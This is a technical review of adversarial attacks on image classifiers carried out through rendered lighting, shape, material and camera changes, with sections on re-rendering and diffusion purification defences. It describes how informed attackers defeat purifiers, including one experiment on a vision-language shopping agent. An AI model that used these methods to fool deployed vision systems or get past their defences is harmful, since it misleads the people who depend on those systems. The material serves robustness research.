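An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ and alignment $a$ is roughly as effective as an image-space attacker with the smaller budget $a\epsilon$. The subspace's dimension matters only through its effect on $a$. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, no change within it, however large, affects a linear classifier's output.

A single direction can be enough to fool a network if it aligns well with the gradient. In an image of 784 values, a change along a random direction must be about 28 times as large as a change along the gradient to have the same effect. If the direction carries a quarter of the gradient's squared length, its alignment is 0.5 and the change must be only twice as large. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradient at 1,000 images and extracted the direction that the gradients shared most strongly. On separate test images,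 the share misclassified after a change along this direction rose rapidly as the allowed change grew. The networks were small, and the most realistic task was telling handwritten zeros from eights, but the method explains why one fixed pattern can fool a network on many images.

Geometry and optics determine a renderer's subspace. It is neither random nor chosen to match the gradient, so its alignment with the gradient has to be measured. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) mainly attacked face classifiers by editing attributes such as glasses and age, but they also built an artificial problem in which they could set the number of dimensions. They made 500 noisy images of 10 by 10 pixels from ten handwritten digits and trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The network was 99.6% accurate on test images.

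One attack added any combination of $k$ fixed patterns to the image. A second could only rescale the parts of the image that already matched those patterns. Accuracy fell as $k$ grew under both attacks, and the additive attack lowered it more at every $k$. Setting negative values to zero after the change, a simple nonlinearity, weakened both attacks. Joshi and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

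Both restrictions have counterparts in a renderer. The renderer multiplies light by albedo, so a lamp can barely brighten a black patch, while an attacker who edits pixels can brighten it at will. The shading formula also sets a lamp's contribution to zero wherever the surface faces away from it, so adjusting that lamp has no effect on those points.

They also proved a bound for a simpler case, a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$ that separates two clouds of points centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with spread $\sigma$. If the columns of $U$ are the $k$ allowed patterns and no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the error rate under attack is at most

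$$\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle \hat w, \theta\rangle - k\,\lVert U\rVert_{\infty,1}\,\lVert \hat w^{\top} U\rVert_\infty\,\epsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary. The second is an upper limit on how far the attack can push an input towards that boundary. It contains a measure of the size of the patterns and $\lVert \hat w^{\top} U\rVert_\infty$, the largest overlap between any one pattern and the classifier's weights. If no pattern overlaps the weights, the second term is zero and the attack has no effect. The bound is loose because it multiplies the largest overlap by $k$, as if every pattern overlapped the weights that much, and it is uninformative once the second term exceeds the first. Joshi and colleagues call the analysis stylized and not directly applicable to deep networks.

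### Light on a matte object has about nine dimensions

An environment map with 8,192 directions looks like a generous set of controls. On a matte object most of them are redundant.

Start with one distant lamp that reaches every visible point. If $s$ is an arrow that points to the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's intensity, the brightness formula for a matte surface becomes

$$B = a_p\,(n_x s_x + n_y s_y + n_z s_z)$$

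where $a_p$ is the albedo of the point and $n$ its normal. Whatever the lamp does, the image is a weighted sum of three fixed pictures, one for each component of the normal. Two points with the same normal and albedo always have the same brightness. An attacker who wants one point on a flat table top brighter and its neighbour darker cannot get that from this lamp, or from any number of lamps like it.

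Light from all around adds some freedom, because each lamp now misses the points that face away from it. But a matte surface still blurs the light heavily, since every lamp lights half of all possible normals and its effect fades smoothly towards the edge of that half. Spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of the waves in a Fourier series, describe this blur precisely. They build up any pattern of light from one constant term, three broad gradients, five somewhat finer patterns, and so on. Relative to the constant term, a matte surface passes on two thirds of the strength of the three gradients, a quarter of the next five patterns, none of the seven after that, and about 4% of the following nine.

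Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan showed in 2001 that the first nine terms are enough to render matte objects with an average error of 1%. Equivalently, the light falling on a point is close to a quadratic polynomial in the components of the surface normal there, whatever the surroundings look like. Red, green and blue light each need their own nine numbers, for a total of 27. Games and films widely use this approximation. *ZH3 Publication*, a paper from the games company Activision, treats even 27 numbers per sample as a lot to store.

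Liu and colleagues used 49 terms for each of three colours in their lighting attacks, so most of the 147 numbers had little influence on the picture. When they restricted the light to realistic skies, described by three parameters, they could still fool the network but found it harder. For attacks on shape, they instead allowed more freedom by subdividing their meshes to more than 10,000 corners.

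A 1% error, though negligible in a game, may matter in an attack, because 1% of a mid-grey pixel is 1.3 brightness levels and the pixel attack on AlexNet needed less than one level on average. Strictly speaking, light can also reach many more than nine dimensions. For a convex matte object under any number of distant lamps, the possible images form an illumination cone, whose dimension equals the number of distinct surface normals. It is a cone because brightening all the lamps together scales the image, and switching on two sets of lamps adds their images. A smooth vase could have tens of thousands of distinct normals in view, so its cone could have that many dimensions.

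These two counts are compatible because the cone is extremely thin in most directions. Broad patterns of shading respond strongly to the light, while even a huge change of light alters the fine ones by a barely measurable amount. The projection $P$ gives every reachable pattern equal weight, but an ordinary gradient step changes the image by an amount proportional to $RR^{\top}g$, so a pattern that responds ten times as strongly to the light gets a hundred times the weight. The sign method that Zeng and colleagues used alters these weights but doesn't remove the difference in response. A lighting that fools the network may therefore exist but be practically out of reach for a search of 120 rounds. Lamps also cannot have negative brightness, which rules out some algebraically possible combinations.

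### Shadows, gloss and paint

Cast shadows break the rule that points with the same normal change together, because one point can lie in the shadow of a chair leg while another stays lit. An attacker can therefore darken part of a table top by moving a lamp, and the shadow's edge adds a sharp line to the image that smooth shading could not produce.

Gloss has an even larger effect. A perfect mirror ball reflects each direction of the environment to a different place on its surface, so an attacker who controls the environment map can make a picture appear on the ball. A map with 8,192 directions gives the attacker 8,192 separate controls, compared with nine for a matte surface such as plaster. Most materials fall between the two.

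A painted pattern that the attacker can't change adds no dimensions, because it multiplies each of the nine basic pictures point by point, and there are still nine of them. The pattern can still change the alignment considerably, because fine stripes of paint give even a smooth change of light some fine detail in the image. If the attacker can repaint the object, the restriction largely disappears.

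### Prediction and measurement

Treating the changes reachable in Zeng and colleagues' experiments as random subspaces gives a rough prediction that can be tested against the $p$ values of the successful attacks. For light, the 27 numbers give $\sqrt{602{,}112/27}$, a factor of about 149. For normals, the number of angles overstates the attacker's control. On a matte surface under white light, both angles only make the pixel brighter or darker, so the attacker controls about one number per pixel out of three.

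| Attack | Dimensions assumed | Predicted cost | Ratio of $p$ to the pixel attack, AlexNet | Same, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | 200,704 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Illumination | 27 | 149 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Material | 108 | 75 | 4.5 | 10.8 |

The prediction for normals is very close, perhaps partly by luck, because the estimate ignores gloss and any background around the object. For light, the prediction is wrong by a factor of about thirty. Chance is unlikely to explain this error. For a single rival label, the bounds of Fawzi and colleagues imply that confining the change to a random 27-dimensional subspace makes the smallest successful change 109 to 246 times larger, with at least 90% probability.

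The figure of 149 is only an illustration, and its inputs are debatable. The renderer allowed glossy materials, which add dimensions. If all 8,192 directions of the map counted, the predicted figure would be 8.6. Zeng and colleagues also describe the map as storing one intensity per direction, which implies light without colour. Such light would have nine dimensions on a matte object, and the predicted figure would be 259.

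Part of the discrepancy arises because the experiment could not have recorded a ratio of 149. That ratio would have meant changing every colour value by about 125 levels out of 255, but the limit of 18 levels kept $p$ to at most about 21 times the pixel attack's average on AlexNet. The $p$ for light also covers only the successful attacks, presumably on the images with the best alignment or the smallest margins.

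The limit on pixels did not directly stop the attacks. On ResNet-34, the program trimmed an average of 1.6 pixels per image during the light attack and none during the material attack. The failed attacks must mostly have stalled or run out of rounds while the picture was still well within the limit, perhaps because their steps were small.

The pixel attack's $p$ may also be too high. Its step size was 0.002. If that applies to colours on a scale from 0 to 1, a single step gives a $p$ of 3.5 thousandths, compared with an average of 5.7 thousandths for the whole attack. A finer search might have succeeded with a smaller $p$, and the true ratios would then be larger than those in the table.

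None of this explains how light could fool AlexNet on 69 images while changing them so little. For those images, the first-order account implies an alignment of around 0.2, compared with 0.007 for a random 27-dimensional subspace. The most likely reason is that changes of light are far better aligned with the network's gradient than random patterns are. That would make sense, because shading and contrast across an object, unlike random coloured dots, help a network recognise it. None of these studies measured the alignment for a renderer, although for a matte object this would take only 27 renderings and one gradient of the network, because the image is exactly linear in the strength of the light.

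### Large changes of the scene

All of this assumes that the image responds linearly to the scene, and the network linearly to the image. The first assumption holds well for small tilts of a surface normal but poorly for large ones. For a point lit at 60 degrees, a tilt of 1.7 degrees toward the lamp changes the brightness almost exactly as the derivative predicts, but for a tilt of 30 degrees, the derivative overstates the change by 24%. When the lamp is straight ahead, the derivative is zero, although a large tilt clearly darkens the point.

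Uniform brightening has no first-order effect in the four-pixel example, but it can still succeed if it is large enough. Suppose the second pixel starts at 0.9 and the others are darker than 0.8. Once the brightening exceeds 0.1, the second pixel stays at its maximum of 1 while the other three keep rising. The contributions then no longer cancel, and at a brightening of 0.19 the margin of 0.26 has fallen to zero.

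Rotation and movement depart from the linear account much sooner. Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation. If an attacker were limited to a random six-dimensional subspace of a 448-by-448 image, the linear account would require a change more than 300 times as large as an unrestricted pixel attack needs. But as the object turns, edges sweep across pixels and hidden surfaces come into view, and after a few degrees the picture may have little in common with the linear prediction. The images of a turning object form a curved sheet in the space of all images, and the linear account describes only the flat plane that touches this sheet at the starting point.

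Zeng and colleagues offer a small test of linearity. For some successful attacks in Blender, they applied every combination of four groups of changes (light, rotation, position and colour). In a linear system, the effects on the network's scores would add up. In one case the effects on its confidence nearly did. In another, rotation had little effect by itself, but adding it to the colour change produced a 26% drop in confidence. This is weaker evidence of nonlinearity than it appears, because confidence is a probability and follows an S-shaped curve as the underlying score changes. The same change in score therefore affects confidence much more near 50% than near 99%.

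The theorems must also account for curvature in the network. In Dohmatob and colleagues' bounds for smooth classifiers, a larger budget stops helping beyond a point that depends on how quickly the gradient changes direction, because directions that were useful at the start may be useless further on. They may just as easily become more useful, and an attacker who recomputes the gradient after each step can exploit that. The number of dimensions is therefore a reasonable guide to attacks that must stay nearly invisible, but a poor guide to attacks that can rotate an object by 40 degrees or change the sun's position.

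## Can a change of scene reproduce a pixel perturbation?

A pixel attack produces a picture that no renderer made. To find out whether some scene could have produced it anyway, Zeng and colleagues ran their method in reverse. They took a successful pixel perturbation $\Delta Y$ and searched for a change $\Delta X$ of normals, light and material that would minimize

$$\lVert\, Y + \Delta Y - r(X + \Delta X) \,\rVert_1$$

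This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the colour values of the attacked picture and those of the rendered one. The search began at the original scene $X$, which they knew because they had rendered it themselves. They tried three step sizes, from 0.001 down to 0.00001, each with both ordinary gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step to each parameter.

The distance stayed almost constant. AlexNet kept the wrong label for only 8 of the 233 images and returned to the true label for the vast majority of the others. This fits what Zeng and colleagues said in their conference talk, that the scene could not explain the pixel noise in 97% of cases.

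### No such scene, or a poor search?

Zeng and colleagues leave two explanations open. Either no allowed scene renders to anything close to the attacked picture, or such scenes exist and the optimizers did not find them. Some arithmetic suggests that both explanations are partly right.

On a grey surface under white light, tilting a pixel's normal moves its red, green and blue values up or down together. If the attack moved each value by the same amount, up or down at random, all three moves agree in a quarter of the pixels, and a tilt can match them exactly. In the other pixels, two moves agree. A tilt that matches those two leaves the third value off by twice the original amount, so the pixel's distance from the attacked image drops from three units to two. Averaged over the object, tilting the normals alone should therefore halve the distance. If the object fills only half the picture,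 the total should still fall by a quarter, even though the normals can't change the background. The tilts required are mostly under half a degree. A search that left the distance almost unchanged therefore missed scenes that were noticeably closer.

One likely cause is that the search changed the light and the material along with the normals. A small change to either alters every pixel of the object and can add more distance than tilting the normals removes. The smallest step size, 0.00001, was probably also too small. If each round moves a normal by one step, 120 rounds tilt it by only 0.07 degrees, which changes the grey point in the earlier example by about a fifth of a brightness level.

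But even a perfect search would probably have restored the true label on most images. The pixel attack stops as soon as another class scores higher than the correct one, so a scene that reproduces only part of the perturbation usually leaves the correct class with the highest score. By the projection argument, normals that control about one colour value in three would keep roughly a third of the perturbation's effect on the margin.

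The recovered labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search started from the true scene. If the search barely changes that scene, the rendering is nearly identical to the original image, which the network already classified correctly.

### Paint can reproduce any perturbation

The result would have been very different if the search could have repainted the object point by point. Liu and colleagues write the image of a matte surface as albedo times shading $F$, so the same object in the same light reproduces an attacked picture exactly if its albedo is

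$$\rho' = \frac{Y + \Delta Y}{F}$$

If an attack raises the red value of the earlier grey point from 102 to 107 and lowers its blue value to 98, an albedo of 0.84 in red and 0.77 in blue reproduces both changes. The formula fails only where the required albedo exceeds 1 or where the shading is zero, since no paint can brighten a point that receives no light.

The material parameters in the inverse experiment applied to the whole object, so the search could not vary albedo from point to point. In their talk, Zeng and colleagues called such changes unrealistic to implement. Their negative result depends on what the scene description permits, because pixel perturbations are easy to reproduce with paint but hard to reproduce with light, gloss or shape.

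### Re-rendering as a defence

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a defender might exploit this by inferring the scene behind an incoming picture, rendering that scene again, and classifying the new picture. They expected most pixel attacks to fail against such a system, but they did not build one.

The defender's task is harder than the experimenters' because the attacked picture is the only evidence of the original scene. A dark patch in a single picture may be a shadow, dark paint or a surface facing away from the lamp.

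The scene description also has to be detailed enough to represent ordinary pictures without being able to represent perturbations. If albedo could vary freely across a surface, the system would copy the perturbation into the object's surface color and render it back intact. But a description with no detailed surface color would lose the lettering on a sign or the spots on a leopard, which the classifier may need.

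One way an attacker who knows of the defence can try to get around it is to look for pixel changes that make the inferred scene wrong in a way that helps the attack. If a neural network infers the scene and the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can guide this search with the derivative of the final scores with respect to the incoming pixels, which the chain rule gives.

The attacker can also change the scene itself. In the combined attack on normals, light and material, each picture that fooled AlexNet is, apart from a little trimming, exactly what the renderer produces from some scene description. A perfect re-rendering would therefore reproduce both the picture and AlexNet's mistake. An imperfect re-rendering might not do much to prevent the mistake either. In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021), some adversarial objects made with one renderer still fooled the Inception v3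 network in a second renderer, although the two renderers produced very different pictures.

### Classifiers that explain the picture

Interpreting a picture by trying to generate it is called analysis by synthesis. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a classifier of this kind that Schott and colleagues built for handwritten digits. The classifier has a separate generative model for each digit. Given a picture, it searches each model for the settings that best account for it, then picks the digit whose model fits best.

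This classifier withstood attacks better than a network trained on adversarial examples when the attacker changed few pixels or kept the root-sum-of-squares change small. It was weak against an attacker who could change every pixel slightly. A binary version resisted that attacker, but it works only on greyscale images.

Alirezaei (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used a single generative model that takes the class as an input. The method was extremely robust against black-box attacks, but for white-box attacks Alirezaei claims only that it improves on ordinary classifiers. Part of its protection may therefore have come from the attacker not knowing the model's internals.

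Photographs of solid objects are harder to generate pixel by pixel, so later systems render features, the intermediate outputs of a neural network, instead. RCNet, the classifier in *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), stores a mesh for each category, with a learned texture made of features instead of colours. It extracts a map of features from the photograph, renders each category's mesh into another, and adjusts the pose to match the two maps as closely as possible. It then chooses the category with the best match.

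*NOVUM* (2023) also matches image features to a 3D model of the object. Its examples include partly hidden objects and corrupted pictures that at least one competing method got wrong. These pictures are difficult, but nobody computed them to defeat the classifier. An informed attacker's obvious target in either system would be the network that extracts the features, which is vulnerable to pixel changes just as a classifier is.

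### Purifiers and informed attackers

Input purification also replaces the incoming picture with a natural one close to it, but uses a generative model trained on images, rather than a scene, to determine what is natural. DiffPure, the method introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then cleans the image with a diffusion model trained to remove noise. Researchers have attacked purifiers much more thoroughly than re-rendering classifiers, so the purifiers' record is probably the best guide to how re-rendering would fare.

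Early evaluations of purifiers were too favourable. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the usual attacks had been designed for a different kind of defence and might not be the strongest against purifiers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared several evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 8 levels. Without an attack, accuracy on the purified images was about 90%.

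| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gradient computed as if the purifier left the picture unchanged | 81.4% |
| Original evaluation, 2022 | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 45.8% |

Li and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole purifier, averaging over 20 runs at each of 200 steps because the purifier's noise differs on every run. Doubling either number did not lower the accuracy further. The shortcut in the first row works fairly well against JPEG compression or blurring, which barely alter a clean picture. A diffusion purifier alters even clean pictures a lot, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives this as the reason the shortcut fails there.

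Removing the perturbation may explain little of the accuracy that remains. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes that accuracy mainly to randomness, which hides the effective directions from the attacker. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers rarely restore the network's original response and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation. In a small test on 64 images in *Keep It Real* (2025), a diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or 9 images, after 100 attack steps. The purifier itself may have caused some of those errors, because its random output can make a classifier fail on an image it otherwise gets right.

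Some newer purifiers adjust the picture step by step until a diffusion model scores it as natural. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) present one and warn that an attack which does not differentiate properly through those steps can make the defence look much more robust than it is. The same warning would apply to re-rendering, because inferring a scene usually takes a similar search. They also cite DiffBreak, an attack that defeated standard diffusion purifiers with perturbations that vary smoothly across the picture. Changes of shading are also smooth, so a purifier meant for fine noise could easily fail to remove them.

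In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on a shopping agent built on a current model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to choose one of five products on a web page, and the attacker could change the photo of a wrong product by up to 64 levels. With a fast diffusion purifier, the agent's accuracy was 87.5% when the attacker did not know about the purifier and 57.5% when the attacker knew and optimized through it. A version with more noise raised accuracy against the informed attacker to 80.8%, but accuracy on unattacked pages was slightly lower. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40% against the uninformed attacker and 8.3% against the informed one. These tests used 60 pages, and a better informed attack could lower accuracy with the diffusion purifiers further.

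In the same experiments, the fast purifier left a median of 91% of the energy of smooth perturbations in the attacked photo, but the agent still often chose correctly.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much purification lowers accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points for purification at full resolution. Re-rendering with coarse textures would presumably also lose small text.

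### Training on rendered attacks

A renderer can also supply attacked pictures for training a network before it is deployed. Liu and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to which they added 100 rendered pictures of oranges, less than 0.2% of the total. In one version the light on the oranges was random, and in another they recomputed it in every pass through the data to fool the network in its current state. They tested the trained networks on 500 real photographs of oranges, taken in a laboratory under different patterns of projected light.

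| Training data | Accuracy on the orange photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 rendered oranges, random light | 40.4% |
| With 100 rendered oranges, adversarial light | 65.8% |

Each figure is an average over five networks. In this rare case, training on simulated attacks improved results on real photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test stayed at about 77% in all three versions.

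The first jump in accuracy probably has more to do with the oranges in the rendered pictures than with the lighting. Those pictures showed oranges on plain grey backgrounds, so they looked more like the laboratory photographs than typical CIFAR-100 pictures do. The test also contained only oranges, so a network that had simply become more likely to answer "orange" would have scored better. The unchanged CIFAR-100 accuracy rules out an extreme bias toward that answer, but it doesn't show how the network would label an apple under the same projector.

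The increase from 40.4% to 65.8% is better evidence for adversarial light, since both versions had 100 rendered oranges. But the random and adversarial lights had different limits on how far they could differ from the starting light, and a different random range might have narrowed the gap. All the networks were tested on the same fixed photographs, so the test measures resistance to unusual light, not to an attacker who adapts the light to the retrained network.

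Jain and colleagues adapted three pixel attacks to change scene parameters, mainly rotation, and tested them on a VGG-16 network with rendered ShapeNet objects. For each attack, they retrained the network on pictures that the attack had produced against the original network. They then ran new attacks on the retrained networks.

| Attack | Original network | Retrained, pictures made against the original | Retrained, new attack |
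|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign method | 54.7% | 93.6% | 79.7% |
| Gradient descent | 68.5% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.3% | 95.0% | 87.9% |

Testing only on the old kind of attack picture would have overstated the gain in accuracy, by about 14 percentage points for the iterated sign method, but most of the gain remained. Retraining against one attack also helped against the other two. In a survey, 30 people identified the objects in 15 of the attacked pictures correctly 98% of the time, so the network's mistakes were not due to unrecognizable objects. Jain and colleagues tested only rendered pictures, which leaves open whether the gain would carry over to a camera.

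Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, got no benefit from retraining, but they used lists of 100 numbers instead of pictures. Each list was a point from one of two clearly separate regions, and the network had to tell which. It was more than 99% accurate on random test points, yet a gradient-free search found a misclassified point near every point that the network had classified correctly. After they added 20,000 of these misclassified points to the 100,000 training points and trained again, the search still succeeded every time.

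Madan and colleagues explain that the added points came from the same regions as the original data, so retraining only added slightly more of the same data, far less than robustness required. Increasing the size of each example from 20 numbers to 100 raised the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers per example, even 10 million examples were not enough.

The other two studies probably filled gaps in what the network had seen. Jain and colleagues found that random rotations of up to 43 degrees cut the original network's accuracy to 58%, even without a search for harmful ones. The training pictures had evidently not prepared the network for such poses, so a modest number of new examples could teach it a lot. They could do the same for a network that had hardly seen an orange in strange light. In the experiment of Madan and colleagues, the network had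 drawn its boundary slightly wrong in a great many places, and there was no such gap to fill.

The tests also differ in what counts as success. Madan and colleagues count a point as vulnerable if the search finds any mislabeled point nearby within the same region, so retraining could have pushed those mistakes further away without lowering the count. Accuracy on a fixed set of photographs can improve a great deal even if an attacker who searches for new lighting still succeeds.

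Training on altered pictures may help less with real photographs in general than the oranges suggest. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested networks on photographs of objects with unfamiliar shapes, poses and textures, or in unfamiliar surroundings and weather. Strongly altering the training pictures, for example by changing their style, helped only slightly and sometimes did harm, though none of the alterations were made with a renderer. Building 3D structure into the model looked more promising. On objects of unfamiliar shape, a model that compares the picture with a 3D mesh estimated the pose to within 30 degrees in 51.7% of cases, against 43.5% for an ordinary network.

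## Later experiments that limit the change in the scene, not in the pixels

Later studies dropped Zeng and colleagues' limit of 18 brightness levels on the change to each pixel. Some instead limited the scene parameters, such as how far a point on a surface may move, and others only discouraged changes that look unnatural. Several also searched much longer, or without gradients. In these studies, changes to light, shape and viewpoint often fool a network. However, each study altered several conditions at once, so it takes some work to tell which ones mattered.

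### Budgets for light and shape

Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet, by changing the light on a rendered object or the object's shape. They compared computed changes with random ones. In both cases, each of the 147 numbers describing the light could change by at most 0.1, and each corner of the mesh could move by at most 0.002 along each axis. Over 10,000 lights and 10,000 shapes, the computed changes fooled the network more often.

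They argue for such budgets mainly by showing pictures. Their examples come in three sizes, with the most changed colour value moving by 0.12, 0.53 or 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the smallest change is about 31 brightness levels, well over the old limit of 18, and the largest is 209. At that size a pixel attack makes the picture look plainly artificial, while the relit or reshaped object still passes for an ordinary rendering. Because 0.82 describes only the most changed value in the picture, one side of an object going from bright to dark is enough to produce it, even if the rest hardly changes.

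The attacks were also faster, normally taking fewer than ten rounds and a few seconds, compared with up to 120 rounds and 12 minutes for Zeng and colleagues. Much of the difference in time comes from the faster renderer, but the attacks probably took fewer rounds because the looser budget allows larger steps.

Some of the resulting mistakes are mild and others are severe. The network recognised a T-shirt with 86% probability under the original light, but under the altered light it chose "miniskirt" at 28%, with "t-shirt" at 21%. Slightly reshaping a banana changed the network's answer from "banana" at 99% to "slug" at 91%.

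Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attack still works from a new viewpoint. They collected 500 views of an object that the network classified correctly, computed the attack from one or five of them, and tried it on the others. The altered light fooled the network in 29.4% of unseen views when computed from one view and in 64.2% when computed from five. For altered shapes, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%.

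This difference probably arises because attacks on shape make finer changes than attacks on lighting. A point on a matte surface looks equally bright from every direction, so both kinds of change keep their effect on the surface when the camera moves. A new light brightens or darkens whole sides of the object, which still look brighter or darker from the next viewpoint. An attack on shape builds a fine pattern of slopes to match the network's gradient in one picture. After the camera moves, the pattern falls on other pixels, stretched or squeezed, and no longer matches the gradient. The light may also have changed the pictures more, since the two budgets are in different units.

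Changing the lighting was a far weaker attack than changing the shape in Zeng and colleagues' fixed views, but it is the stronger of the two when the camera moves, at least for this renderer and network.

The attacked scenes also fooled networks that were not used in the attack. Of 5,000 scenes altered to fool a ResNet, those with altered light fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time and the more modern DenseNet 43.5% of the time. Those with altered shapes fooled AlexNet 70.3% of the time and DenseNet 40.1%.

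### Thousands of free vertices

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) achieved the highest success rates in *MeshAdv* by moving the corners, or vertices, of a mesh. They used objects of seven classes, including aeroplanes, bicycles and sofas, each with a single surface colour. They rendered each class in 72 combinations of viewpoint and light, chosen so that both target networks, DenseNet and Inception-v3, classified every picture correctly. The attack then had to make the network return each of the other six classes in turn, which is harder than causing any mistake.

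Changes of shape succeeded in every case against DenseNet and in 99.8% of cases against Inception-v3. The rate against Inception-v3 was 98.6% when counting only the hardest target class for each picture. Repainting the surface worked equally well, as expected, since it is close to changing pixels.

Xiao and colleagues set no hard limit on the change of shape. The attack minimised

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert^2$$

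The first term is small when the network returns the target class. In the second, $\Delta v_i$ is the movement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, so the sum is small when neighbouring vertices move together. This penalises roughness but not a smooth shift of a whole wing. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the search for a good value took five rounds of 1,000 steps each, about forty times as many steps in total as Zeng and colleagues allowed.

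To check that the objects remained recognisable, Xiao and colleagues showed the pictures to 49 people for two seconds each and asked them to choose between the true class and the class the attack had aimed for. The participants chose the true class in 99.29% of 3,820 trials. This is an easy test to pass, because a person could notice that an aeroplane looks dented and still not take it for a bicycle.

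The earlier attack on normals may have relied on normals that fit no surface. Moving vertices always produces a surface, and it worked practically every time, so a high success rate doesn't require impossible normals. The normals that Zeng and colleagues found may still have been impossible.

#### What a finer mesh adds

Both teams refined their meshes before the attack, which gave them more numbers to adjust. If 5,000 vertices are visible and each contributes roughly one useful number, the square-root rule predicts that, for random directions in a 224-by-224 picture, the attack needs a change about 5.5 times as large as a pixel attack does. For an attack that adjusts only the 27 numbers that describe most of the light on a matte object, the predicted factor is about 75.

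A finer mesh also makes each movement more powerful, as follows from a formula that Liu and colleagues use for the derivative of a triangle's normal. If one corner moves a small distance $\delta$ at right angles to the triangle, the triangle tilts by about

$$\text{tilt} \approx \frac{\delta}{h}$$

radians, where $h$ is the distance from that corner to the opposite edge. Take a sphere one unit across. With 1,000 vertices, its triangles are about 0.052 units high, and moving a corner by 0.002 tilts a triangle by about 2.2 degrees. With 10,000 vertices the triangles are about 0.016 high, and the same movement tilts them by 7 degrees. For the grey point lit at 60 degrees in the earlier example, a tilt toward the lamp of 2.2 degrees adds about 7 brightness levels, and one of 7 degrees adds about 20.

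A limit on displacement therefore becomes looser as the mesh becomes finer, so "at most 0.002" is hard to interpret without the size of the triangles. The smoothness penalty of Xiao and colleagues partly compensates for this because it penalises differences in movement between neighbouring vertices, which a steep tilt requires. Their maps of the attacks show the largest movements at sharply curved places near the camera, such as edges. They point out that a displacement changes the normals most in these places.

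Their attacks also worked less well from new viewpoints, though better than Liu and colleagues' 3.6% suggests. Attacks that used 15 views spread over 15 degrees produced the target class in 79% of unseen views from the same range. Attacks that used only five views spread over 60 degrees produced it in 28%. A narrow range is an easier test because each unseen view is close to one the attack has used.

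### Few parameters and a search without gradients

Besides the experiment with lists of numbers described earlier, Madan and colleagues attacked pictures using only a few controls. Ten numbers describe the camera (its position, the point it is aimed at, its upward direction and its field of view), and eleven describe each of the one to four lamps. The researchers rendered about half a million pictures of ShapeNet objects in 11 classes, with randomly chosen cameras and lamps, and trained several networks on them. The attack then started from a correctly classified scene and searched for a similar one that the network misclassified, staying within the range of scenes used in training.

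Gradient descent through the renderer did poorly at finding such mistakes. The paper attributes this to the small number of parameters. A gradient gives the best direction for a very small step. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, some direction nearly always helps, but with three camera coordinates there may be none, even if a somewhat larger move would cause a mistake.

They instead used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that needs no gradients. It draws a batch of random scenes around the starting point, renders them, and ranks them by the probability the network assigns to the correct class, lowest first. It then moves the centre of the next batch toward the best scenes and widens the batch in the directions where those scenes lay. The search stopped when the network first made a mistake or after 15 rounds. Because it only compares results, it can cross flat regions and the sudden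 jumps that occur when an edge passes over a pixel.

The table below gives the size of each change as a percentage of the parameters' range in training, averaged over successful attacks only. Accuracy is measured on unattacked pictures.

| Network | Accuracy | Fooled by moving the camera | Average move | Fooled by changing the light | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
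| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

ViT and the two DeiT networks are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The first two networks in the table have designs that make them less sensitive to shifts of the picture, but small camera movements still fooled them about half the time.

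These high rates depend heavily on how accurate the networks were before the attack. A network that gets a quarter of ordinary scenes wrong makes mistakes throughout the parameter space, and Madan and colleagues found no region where those mistakes clustered, so a search among neighbouring scenes will find one fairly often. The camera attack's success rate falls almost steadily as the networks' accuracy rises, from about 85% for the three transformers to 45% for the most accurate network. Each rate also rests on only 20 pictures, drawn ten times over, so differences of a few points mean little.

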